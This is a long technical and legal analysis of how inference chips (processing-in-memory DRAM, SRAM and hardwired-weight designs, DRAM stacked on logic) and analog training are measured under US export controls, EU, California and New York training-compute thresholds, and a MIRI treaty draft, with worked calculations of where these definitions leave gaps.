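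All of these designs hold few weights for their size, because an SRAM cell takes up much more area than a DRAM cell. Corsair has about 0.6 megabytes of SRAM per square millimetre, and the WSE-3 has about 1. The HC1's fixed weights take up somewhere between 3 and 6 gigabytes, or about 4 to 7 megabytes per square millimetre. This higher density is the main practical benefit of fixing the weights permanently.

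At 4 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B would need 18 Corsair cards, spread over three servers. One way to split the model is to give each card a few layers and pass the token from card to card. Reading all the weights in turn would take about 230 microseconds, and with one user, 17 of the 18 cards would be idle at any moment.

The other way is to give every card a slice of every layer. The cards can then read their slices simultaneously in about 13 microseconds, but they have to combine their partial results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Bhoja puts the delay at 0.65 microseconds between cards in the same server and 2 microseconds between servers. At the longer delay, the exchanges alone could take about 320 microseconds per token. Bhoja complains that "collective latency is drowning out FLOPS". d-Matrix combines the two methods by slicing layers within a server and passing tokens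 between servers.

The next table shows how many units would hold a model at 4 bits per weight, with no room for the cache.

| | Units for 70 billion weights | Units for a trillion weights | Combined TPP for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1 | 4 | About 63,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1 | 12 | Roughly 350,000 or more |
| Chips as dense as the HC1 | 9 | 125 | 272,000 or more |
| Corsair card | 18 | 250 | 9.6 million |

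The Corsair system would draw up to 150 kilowatts and have about 150 times the TPP of the H200s that hold the same weights. It would be close to the combined limit of 12 million TPP that the US applies to some data centres serving Chinese companies remotely. The operator could add only 62 more cards, with 124 gigabytes of SRAM, before reaching that limit. If each conversation needed as much cache as one with Llama 3 70B, the added SRAM could hold the cache for about 95 users with 4,000 tokens each. The operator could serve more by moving some of the cache to the cards' slower DRAM.

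## Memory chips with processors inside

Processing-in-memory (PIM) chips have low scores for the amount of memory they hold, unlike Corsair cards, which have very high ones. Samsung and SK hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, have both built DRAM chips with small digital processors inside. Each device performs about a trillion operations per second, roughly a thousandth of an H200's speed, and these operations are easy to count. The count is low because the processors do only as much arithmetic as the memory next to them can supply data for. That is about right for generating one user's answer, but far too little for most other AI work.

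### One multiplication inside a memory chip

A DRAM chip consists of banks, blocks of memory cells that the chip can read independently. The banks share a narrow set of connections to the outside, so an ordinary processor receives data at only a small fraction of the rate the banks could supply together. Placing a processor beside each bank avoids this limit because each processor reads its bank directly.

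SK hynix's version, Accelerator-in-Memory (AiM), is based on GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. According to *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* (2020), each bank has 16 multipliers for 16-bit numbers, a tree of adders, an accumulator and circuits for activation functions. To multiply a matrix by a vector:

1. The host, the outside processor that controls the memory, copies the input vector into a small buffer that all the banks share.
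2. Each bank reads 16 weights, and its multipliers multiply them by 16 of the inputs.
3. The adders sum the 16 products, and the accumulator adds the sum to a running total.
4. After the last group of weights, a lookup table can apply the activation function, and the host collects the result.

Processing a row of 4,096 weights takes 256 rounds. The weights, which total 8,192 bytes, move only from the memory bank to the processor beside it, and a single number leaves the chip.

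Samsung's HBM-PIM puts similar processors in the layers of an HBM2 stack, with one 16-lane unit for each pair of banks. Patel and Singh give its bandwidth as 4.92 terabytes per second inside the memory and 1.23 at the outside connection. These figures seem to be totals for four stacks, because *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) lists 307 gigabytes per second for the outside connection of one stack. One stack would then have about 1.23 terabytes per second inside, though that paper lists 2 terabytes per second.

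The host still divides the model among the memory chips, issues commands and combines partial results. It also handles prefill and large batches. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024) describes SK hynix's prototype card, AiMX, which uses two FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire with software) for control and communication. Samsung's stack fits in place of ordinary HBM2, and Patel and Singh report that it runs unmodified TensorFlow and PyTorch programs.

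### Scores below 20

Both companies publish speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, so the total processing performance (TPP) of each device is one multiplication:

- HBM-PIM stack: 1.2 TFLOPS × 16 = 19.2
- AiM chip: 1 TFLOPS × 16 = 16

The rule's wording fits both devices because their processors are digital, but they are much too slow to reach its main limit of 4,800. That limit is 250 times the first score and 300 times the second.

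The scores are low by design. In each round, an AiM bank reads 16 weights of 2 bytes each and performs 16 MACs, or 32 operations on 32 bytes. That ratio matches single-user decode with 16-bit weights, so extra multipliers would sit idle.

### The decode calculation

Suppose a PIM device stores a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each. The model has to read all 70 gigabytes for every token. If the device's internal bandwidth is 7 terabytes per second:

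- speed limit: 7,000 ÷ 70 = 100 tokens per second
- operations per token: 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion
- operations per second: 140 billion × 100 = 14 TOPS
- TPP: 14 × 8 = 112

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, but its memory bandwidth would limit it to about 69 tokens per second on the same task. The PIM device would be almost 50% faster, even though its TPP is less than a hundredth of the H200's.

The result doesn't depend on the size of the model or on the precision of its weights. A bandwidth of B terabytes per second delivers 8B/b trillion weights of b bits each second, and each weight needs two operations. Multiplying by the bit length to get TPP cancels b:

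TPP needed for one user = (2 × 8B/b) × b = 16 × B

With 4-bit weights, the same device could generate 200 tokens per second and would still need a TPP of only 112 if the inputs were also 4-bit. With 8-bit inputs it would need 224, because the rule uses the longer of the two bit lengths. A device built only for this job would reach a TPP of 4,800 only with 300 terabytes per second of bandwidth, more than 60 times the H200's.

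### What the chips have run

AiMX comes closest to showing this on real hardware. Patel and Singh report about 330 tokens per second for one user on OPT-6.7B, a 2022 language model with 6.7 billion weights. The model takes up 13.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and each AiM chip holds one gigabyte, so it needs at least 14 chips, which have a combined TPP of 224. An H200's bandwidth would allow at most 358 tokens per second on the same model. This comparison slightly favors the H200, because 358 is an upper limit and 330 is a reported result.

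AiMX also runs well below its theoretical maximum speed. An AiM chip can read its whole gigabyte in about a millisecond, so a set of them could in principle produce 1,000 tokens per second with a model of any size, if every chip worked all the time. The prototype produces about a third of that. Communication between chips may be part of the reason, and *LLM Inference Unveiled* identifies weak connections between PIM chips as a problem future designs need to fix.

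At launch, Samsung claimed that HBM-PIM doubled system performance and cut energy use by over 70%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's New HBM2 Memory Has 1.2 TFLOPS of Embedded Processing Power*. HotHardware's *Samsung's Next-Gen HBM3 And DDR5 Modules To Incorporate In-Memory AI Processing* reports nearly 2.5 times the performance and 60% less energy use for a Xilinx accelerator card fitted with HBM-PIM.

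A later test is more useful because the model is named and both runs used the same type of GPU. Samsung (2023) ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on an AMD MI100 GPU with HBM-PIM and on one with normal HBM. The PIM version was more than twice as fast and about twice as energy-efficient. The prompts were only 32 tokens long, so almost all the work was decode, which suits PIM very well. Even so, a fourfold gain in internal bandwidth only about doubled the speed, as one would expect if the memory processors sped up two-thirds of the work fourfold and the rest took as long as before.

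Samsung also built a cluster of 96 of these GPUs to run a mixture-of-experts model. DIGITIMES reported that the cluster had double the performance and triple the power efficiency of normal HBM, while Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Soups Up 96 AMD MI100 GPUs With Radical Computational Memory* reported that it had 2.5 times the performance and cut power consumption by a factor of 2.67. Taken literally, the Tom's Hardware figures would mean over six times as much work per joule, so the article probably meant energy rather than power.

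The comparison with an Nvidia GPU is weaker. Patel and Singh cite an HBM2-PIM system that, in the parts of inference limited by memory, produced about 348 tokens per second on a GPT model with 1.3 billion weights, 1.6 times as many as an A100. This implies about 218 tokens per second for the A100, which at 16 bits per weight means reading about 570 gigabytes per second. An A100's memory can deliver more than 1,500 gigabytes per second, so a better-tuned A100 would probably have been faster than the HBM2-PIM system.

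All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards. In August 2026, Patel and Singh still called AiMX a prototype and saw the low arithmetic speed of each chip as the main limitation of PIM. UPMEM, a smaller company, ships memory modules with simple general-purpose processors beside the banks.

*New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025) also describes two extensions of Samsung's designs. One, LPDDR-PIM, puts the processors in low-power memory for AI that runs on the user's device. Common standards matter in this market because phone makers want to be able to buy the same part from more than one supplier. In late 2024, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly working together on a standard for LPDDR6-PIM.

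The other extension, CXL-PNM, puts the processor on a memory module, near the DRAM chips but not inside them. One design has 512 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.1 terabytes per second. It could hold DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits per weight. The model uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so the bandwidth would allow up to 59 tokens per second for one user. By the formula above, computing at that rate requires a TPP of about 18. One module with a negligible score could therefore run a large model at a comfortable reading speed for one person at a time.

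### More users, longer prompts and training

SK hynix (2023) makes the commercial case for AiM using the example of a model with 175 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model fills 350 gigabytes and needs five GPUs with a combined bandwidth of 15 terabytes per second. Each token takes 23 milliseconds, and the GPUs use only 0.3% of their peak arithmetic speed. SK hynix concludes that buyers are paying for arithmetic capacity they don't use.

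That is true with one user. But a batch of about 330 users would keep each GPU in the example busy if the users' caches fitted in memory. The PIM device has no spare arithmetic capacity for a second user. The table compares the example device (7 terabytes per second and 14 TOPS) with an H200, again for 70 billion weights at 8 bits, and leaves out the key-value cache.

| Users at once | PIM device, total tokens per second | H200, total tokens per second | TPP needed to give each user 100 tokens per second |
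|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 69 | 112 |
| 2 | 100 | 137 | 224 |
| 10 | 100 | 686 | 1,120 |
| 50 | 100 | 3,430 | 5,600 |

The H200 is already ahead with two users. With 50 users and 4,000 tokens of context each, reading the caches would roughly halve its figure, but the result would still be far above 100.

PIM does worse on long prompts. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, not counting attention. The PIM device would need 100 seconds to process it and the H200 about 0.7 seconds, assuming the GPU runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Training is impractical, because at 14 TOPS the operations used to train Llama 3 70B would take about 14,000 years.

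A designer can add multipliers to serve more users at once, but each extra user in the batch adds 112 to the score, and the device passes the threshold of 4,800 at 43 users. The operation count is therefore a fairly good measure of usefulness for serving in batches. An operator could avoid the limit by buying 50 of the small devices and giving each user their own. Together they would produce 5,000 tokens per second, and each would stay far below the threshold. However, each device would need its own copy of the model, which would require 3.5 terabytes of memory in total.

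Much PIM research concentrates on the parts of a language model that remain limited by memory bandwidth even in large batches. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each expert processes only some of the tokens in a batch. Mixtral 8×7B sends every token to two of its eight experts, so when eight users each have one token in the batch, an expert handles two tokens on average.

The key-value cache looks even more promising because users don't share it. *LLM Inference Unveiled* describes a proposal to process the cache in HBM-PIM while the GPU does the rest, with a reported speedup of 3.24 times over a GPU alone. But newer models have reduced this advantage. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each set of keys and values, so each cached number is used in eight MACs instead of one. At 16 bits, that is eight operations per byte. An HBM-PIM stack with 1.2 TFLOPS could therefore process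 only 150 gigabytes of cache per second, about half of what it could send to a GPU through its ordinary connection. GPT-J and OPT don't share keys and values in this way, so we can learn little about the problem from tests on them.

### DRAM stacked on logic in China

Another way to get high bandwidth is to bond a DRAM die directly onto a logic die. The processor stays on the logic die, where transistors are faster than in a memory chip, and thousands of tiny metal contacts connect the two dies.

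Stacking works well with older manufacturing processes because many slow contacts can together provide high bandwidth. With contacts 10 micrometres apart, a square millimetre has room for 10,000. If each carries one gigabit per second, a bandwidth of 7 terabytes per second requires 56,000 contacts, which take up about 6 square millimetres. A Chinese company could therefore get a lot of bandwidth without importing HBM or using the newest transistors.

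Chips with DRAM bonded to logic have already reached the market in China, but not for language models. The Jasminer X4 used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a task that depended on memory bandwidth much as decode does. In 2022, researchers at Alibaba presented an experimental AI chip that joined 25-nanometre DRAM to 55-nanometre logic and ran recommendation systems. It stored 64 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, one layer of DRAM over an 800-square-millimetre chip would hold 6.4 gigabytes, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need 11 layers or 11 chips.

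The boldest claim of parity with Nvidia is for a planned chip. In late 2025 Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua professor and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, argued that 14-nanometre logic bonded to 18-nanometre DRAM could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre GPUs. Press accounts of his speech gave a speed of 120 TFLOPS, which is a claim and not a measurement. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, the chip would have a TPP of 1,920, with less than half the speed of an A100 and about an eighth that of an H200. Given enough bandwidth and memory, it might match a GPU at decode for a few users, but it would not match one at training or prefill.

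US rules treat these processes as advanced, although they are old by Nvidia's standards. The agency restricts equipment and American help for factories that make "advanced-node" chips, which include logic at 16/14 nanometres or below. For DRAM, the limit set in 2022 was a half-pitch (roughly, half the spacing between lines on the chip) of 18 nanometres. Later limits were derived from a theoretical model, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) replaced them with figures closer to real products. DRAM now counts as advanced if it has a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (vertical wires through the die) per die.

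Stacking more layers could bring even old DRAM under this definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines memory density as the capacity of the whole stack divided by its footprint. One layer like the one on Alibaba's chip has only 0.064 gigabits per square millimetre, but four would have 0.256, which is over the current limit. Taller stacks also usually need vertical wires through the dies, and the same rule controls the tools that etch them. A Chinese designer can get bandwidth from old technology fairly easily, but a design that has to store a large model is more likely to need restricted equipment.

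### The limit on high-bandwidth memory

The 2024 rule also added a paragraph to the main chip entry that doesn't count operations at all. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory by its "memory bandwidth density":

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

The paragraph applies to any DRAM above the limit of 2, whether or not the product follows the industry's HBM standards. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the agency's foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made outside the United States. This matters here because both PIM makers are Korean. Exports of controlled stacks to companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial.

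An HBM-PIM stack is probably covered because of its bandwidth relative to its area. Its external connection carries 307 gigabytes per second and its area is around 100 square millimetres, which gives about 3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The same stack without processors would have the same figure.

Whether AiM exceeds the memory limit depends on which bandwidth counts. A GDDR6 chip of its speed sends about 64 gigabytes per second through its pins, and the usual package measures 14 by 12 millimetres. That gives a density of about 0.4, far below the limit. Using the terabyte per second inside the chip gives about 6, three times the limit. The definition says only "the memory bandwidth", without specifying where to measure it. For an ordinary memory chip, the phrase means the speed at which data comes out, and officials wrote the paragraph to restrict memory that feeds separate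 processors. The lower figure is therefore the better one to use, and AiM falls outside both the memory limit and the arithmetic limit.

The paragraph covers HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface, but not a package that combines HBM with a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Most cases are easy to classify because an H200 is obviously a processor and an ordinary HBM stack is obviously memory.

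A decode device with a separate logic die is much harder to classify. Most of its silicon would be memory, but its only purpose would be to run a model. The rule gives no method for deciding which function dominates. If officials call the example device memory, 3A090.c probably covers it. If they call it a processor, only its TPP matters, and a TPP of 112 puts it outside the entry altogether.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) controls HBM only when it is not part of another product, because the agency considers the controls on the product containing it sufficient. They are sufficient for a GPU, which has a high TPP, but a decode device could contain a lot of HBM without being controlled itself.

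A licence exception for HBM relies on the same idea. It lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries ship stacks with a density below 3.3 to packaging sites. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and distributors can't take part. If the packaging site sends the chips back, the exporter must count the stacks and investigate any discrepancy above 1%. In general, the finished product must also stay below the Bureau's two sets of arithmetic thresholds. A decode device would easily stay below them, so the density limit restricts it more, by confining the exception to older and slower HBM.

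### Bandwidth that never leaves the chip

The January 2026 policy on exports to China also tests the memory bandwidth of whole processors. It sets a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on "total DRAM bandwidth", alongside a TPP limit of 21,000. Chips that fail either test face a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review. A single PIM chip doesn't need this review, because its TPP is too low to require a licence under the arithmetic limits. The bandwidth test matters for a large processor that uses PIM as its memory.

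The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth "between the IC [integrated circuit] and dynamic random access memory (DRAM) ICs". The definition covers DRAM both inside and outside the IC's package. Under another note, this bandwidth counts wherever the DRAM is and however the chip reaches it, unless the exporter already includes it in a separate figure for interconnect bandwidth.

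Read literally, the definition excludes traffic that stays inside the DRAM chip. The word "between" requires two circuits, but a processor and the memory bank beside it are on the same one. The broad note excludes this traffic too, since it also refers to bandwidth between the IC and DRAM ICs. Interconnect bandwidth covers only the chip's inputs and outputs. An exporter could therefore report every figure the rule requires without stating a PIM chip's internal bandwidth.

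Whether the traffic counts depends on where the processor sits:

| Position of the processor | Does its DRAM traffic count? |
|---|---|
| On a separate chip from the DRAM | Yes |
| On a logic die bonded to the DRAM | Probably, if each die is a separate IC |
| On the same die as the DRAM banks | No, on the literal reading |

The middle row is uncertain because US export rules also count a "three dimensional integrated circuit" as a type of IC. A maker could argue that its bonded stack is a single circuit and that all the traffic is internal. The opposing argument seems stronger, because the note about packaged memory treats DRAM as a separate IC even when it shares a package with the processor.

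The gap could change the result for a GPU. If an H200's memory had processors inside and four times as much bandwidth internally as externally, as in Samsung's design, those processors could read up to 19,200 gigabytes per second. The H200's total DRAM bandwidth would still be 4,800, under the limit. Enough arithmetic to use the internal bandwidth for one user would add 16 × 19.2, or about 307, to its TPP, for a total of about 16,139, so it would easily pass both tests. Its maximum speed for a single user of a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits would rise from 69 to 274 tokens per second, though Samsung's test suggests the real gain would be closer to twofold than fourfold.

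Nobody sells such a GPU as a standard product, and the policy's summary says that chips must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The amended regulation doesn't repeat this requirement, so it is unclear how firmly the requirement would exclude a later design. The independent laboratory that tests chips under this policy has to check total DRAM bandwidth, but under the literal definition it has no reason to measure what happens inside the memory.

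## Training-run thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The EU, California and New York impose extra duties on developers of large AI models when training uses more than a set number of operations. None of these laws rates individual chips, and a developer can calculate the total from the model itself. But the laws specify the type of operation, and a company that trained a model on analog hardware could argue that it had performed very few operations of that type.

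This argument is not close to arising, because the lowest of these thresholds is over five million times the number of operations in the largest simulated analog training run described earlier.

### The wording of the laws

Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a provider can try to rebut the presumption. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

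The act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Floating-point numbers are real numbers that computers typically store as a whole number of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. For example, a computer can store 0.375 as 3 × 2^−3.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The phrase comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

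New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with looser wording. It counted "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", again with a threshold of 10^26, and covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million. Amendments in 2026 brought it much closer to California's law, and its definition now appears to use California's phrase. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

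The US government also briefly had a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created export entry 4E091, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to any country. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

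| Text | Threshold | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Operations "involving floating-point numbers" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | "Integer or floating-point operations" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 | "Computational operations", with integer and floating-point as examples |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 | Apparently the same as California |
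| US entry 4E091, never enforced | 10^26 or more | "Operations" of no particular type |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed a few definitions in the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this one. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model.

### Counting from the model or from the hardware

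In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that describe two methods for estimating training compute. Providers can use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

The first method is the six-operations rule from the first section, which gives the approximate total C for a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

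6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute was almost four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the California and New York thresholds. The model passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training.

The formula is simple but fairly accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more detailed calculation for the same model gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The study, written for the Commission's research centre, doesn't represent the Commission's position.

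For a mixture of experts, P should include only the weights that the model uses for each token. Including all of DeepSeek R1's weights would make its total 18 times too high.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the GPUs would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

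On ordinary chips, the two methods tend to agree. In a draft of the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) applied both to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The first method gave 1.98 × 10^22 operations. The second, based on the developer's records of about 35,000 A100-hours at 56% utilisation, gave 2.1 × 10^22.

Under both methods, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. This avoids the bit-length problem that analog chips have under the US export rule.

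### The same model on an analog machine

Suppose someone trains the 405-billion-parameter model on 10 million of the 256-by-256 crossbars from the first section. These have enough devices for the whole model at one device per weight. The crossbars do all the arithmetic, including the gradients, and run for 100 days at a third of their peak speed. Nobody knows how to build this machine, but it is useful for comparing the methods.

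The first method again gives 3.8 × 10^25, because the model and the training data are the same.

The second method gives the same answer only if everyone agrees on the crossbar's peak speed:

| Assumption about the peak | Speed of one crossbar | Total for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations per MAC | 1.31 TOPS | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| The 2022 US export formula | 2.62 TOPS | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Analog operations don't count | 0 | 0 |

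The disagreement could change which laws apply. If the crossbars take each 8-bit input as eight separate pulses, the builder needs 80 million crossbars to finish in the same time. Counting every pulse as a full set of MACs then gives about 3 × 10^26 operations, well over the American thresholds. Counting only complete multiplications again gives 3.8 × 10^25, which is below them.

The choice of peak does not affect the second method's total if engineers calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the machine processes per second, as they often do. They use the model to work out how many operations per second those tokens need, then divide by the peak. Doubling the peak halves the utilisation, from a third to a sixth in the example, and leaves the total unchanged. But this makes the second method much less useful, because it is then the same calculation as the first. The two methods are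 independent only if the operator measures utilisation some other way, such as by recording how often the crossbars are active, and in that case the choice of peak changes the total.

A regulator wants two independent estimates because a developer might misreport the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing both and taking their harmonic mean, a kind of average that gives more weight to the smaller number. That would work badly for analog hardware, because if a developer claimed that the hardware performed almost no countable operations, one estimate would be close to zero and so would the average.

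### Whether a current is a floating-point number

On a literal reading, analog operations don't count as floating-point operations, because a floating-point number has a whole-number part and an exponent, and a current of 0.5 microamperes has neither. An analog array would therefore perform no floating-point operations, even if it multiplies the same matrices as a GPU, and only the digital circuits around it would perform any.

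The purposive argument is that the laws use operations to estimate what a model might be able to do. Two models with the same weights have the same abilities, whether their developers trained them with transistors or light. On this view, a floating-point operation is a unit of the mathematics done in training, whatever hardware does it, just as horsepower is a unit of power for engines as well as horses.

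The purposive reading seems much stronger for the EU. The European Commission asks providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and its hardware formula covers "GPUs or other hardware units". The annex on counting doesn't mention analog arithmetic, but a rule that counted the same training differently on different hardware would defeat its purpose. EU courts also give a lot of weight to a law's purpose.

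The literal reading gives awkward results even for digital chips. A developer could train a model with 8-bit integers on ordinary GPUs and claim to have used no floating-point operations. The definition also includes "assignment", which in programming means storing a value. If storing each result counted, every MAC would be three operations instead of two, and the training total for the 405-billion-parameter model would be 5.7 × 10^25. The Commission's own formula leaves out assignments, so it already departs from the literal definition.

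The wording leaves some room for both readings. An operation could "involve" floating-point numbers if a chip receives and returns them, even if it uses currents in between. The definition also describes how computers "typically" represent the numbers, which doesn't clearly require every machine to represent them that way.

California's wording is broader in that it includes integers. IBM's 64-core chip takes 8-bit integers as input and its converters produce 12-bit integers, so someone looking only at what enters and leaves the array could reasonably call that an integer operation. But the law names two types of operation and doesn't add "any other". American courts tend to stay closer to the words than EU courts, so a developer would probably have a better chance with the literal argument in California. The version of the RAISE Act that New York passed in 2025 would have left the least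 room for that argument, because "e.g." makes integer and floating-point operations examples rather than a complete list. If the amended act uses California's phrase, it leaves more room. Entry 4E091 would have avoided most of the problem because it doesn't name a type of operation.

Even if the literal reading were accepted, it might not help a developer much. In the simulated training described earlier, a digital processor calculates the gradients, which account for a third of the arithmetic. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, still above the EU threshold. If analog arrays also calculated the gradients, the remaining digital work would be mostly attention. The difference between the simple and detailed estimates suggests that this work would take around 3 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold.

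Even if a model falls below the EU threshold, the Commission can designate it as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of parameters and the size of its data set, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. California's law gives officials no similar power.

Erben and colleagues don't settle the analog question, but their advice on BitNet models, which also use unusual arithmetic, could cause trouble. These models have 1-bit weights, which replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the "actual operations performed" and suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. At that value, a BitNet model with 405 billion parameters and the same training data would total 10^24 operations.

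That is a poor precedent for analog hardware. The 0.16 comes from dividing 6 by an estimated energy saving of about 38-fold, not from counting operations. If regulators did the same for analog chips, a more efficient chip would lower the total for a model with the same abilities. This method also fits badly with the Commission's rule that precision doesn't matter.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

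Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models or by the same model. Generating that text is inference, so developers could do it on chips unsuited to training, such as d-Matrix's Corsair cards. Whether those operations count toward a training threshold depends on the law.

The EU's compute total for a model includes the operations used to generate its training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, generating all 100 counts. A model performs about two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on one. If the answers are of equal length, each token kept for training therefore takes about 20 operations per weight to generate (10 × 2) and 6 to train on, so generation is about 77% of the total.

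The Commission also lists work that providers can leave out:

- testing a model without changing it;
- failed experiments whose results the developer discards;
- training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the larger "teacher" model when a smaller one learns from it, a process called distillation.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The Commission's 2025 draft explicitly counted reinforcement learning from human feedback toward training compute. The final guidelines count any compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Generating the attempts probably counts too, since they are private data that the model produces for its own training.

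Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on it took about 10^11, roughly 540 times fewer. The ratio may be different for language models, but a total that left out generating the attempts could miss most of the operations.

Erben and colleagues would count attempts that depend on the current state of the model and leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They acknowledge that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which names synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

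California's law counts computing power used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but doesn't mention synthetic data. The total probably includes the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but probably not a data set that another model wrote beforehand. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to write the data. The model is under the California threshold if only the training counts, and over it at 1.1 × 10^26 if writing the data counts too.

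The original RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, even if the smaller model's own total was far below 10^26 operations.

### Chips that only run finished models

If a chip's output never becomes training data, its operations don't count toward a training-run threshold. An operator could therefore run any number of processing-in-memory devices or Taalas cards for years without adding to a model's total.

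If a model's training passed the threshold, its developer has the same duties whether customers run the model on H200s or on chips with the weights built in. The operations used to answer users aren't counted, but they can eventually match the number used in training. Llama 3.1 405B reaches that point after generating about 47 trillion tokens.

Many recent models give better answers when they spend longer reasoning about a problem, so their abilities don't come only from training. This makes training-compute thresholds a weaker guide to risk. Erben and colleagues list longer reasoning among the reasons why the link between training compute and capability has weakened. The Commission's draft guidelines excluded methods that improve a model only while it is in use, such as scaffolding, which is software around a model that might let it use tools or check its own work.

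Efficient inference chips make long reasoning cheaper, but the operations used to answer questions don't add to a model's training total. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, stays under it even if its operator lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning per question instead of 1,000. Each answer then takes about 100 times as many operations, or more once attention over the longer text is included.

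## Definitions that would count unfamiliar hardware

Regulators can apply a law on training runs by counting operations from the model, so the hardware used hardly matters. A treaty that limits who may hold AI chips requires a rating of the hardware itself, often before anyone has trained anything on it. Several groups have drafted such treaties or parts of them. The most detailed draft uses the US formula for total processing performance (TPP).

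### What the treaty drafts cover

That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and put every sizeable group of AI chips in a monitored facility.

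The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an Nvidia H100 GPU, which is 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. A group of connected chips needs monitoring if it exceeds either of two limits:

- 16 H100-equivalents, or a combined TPP of 253,184
- the memory of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit of 16 would affect few hobbyists. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that limit.

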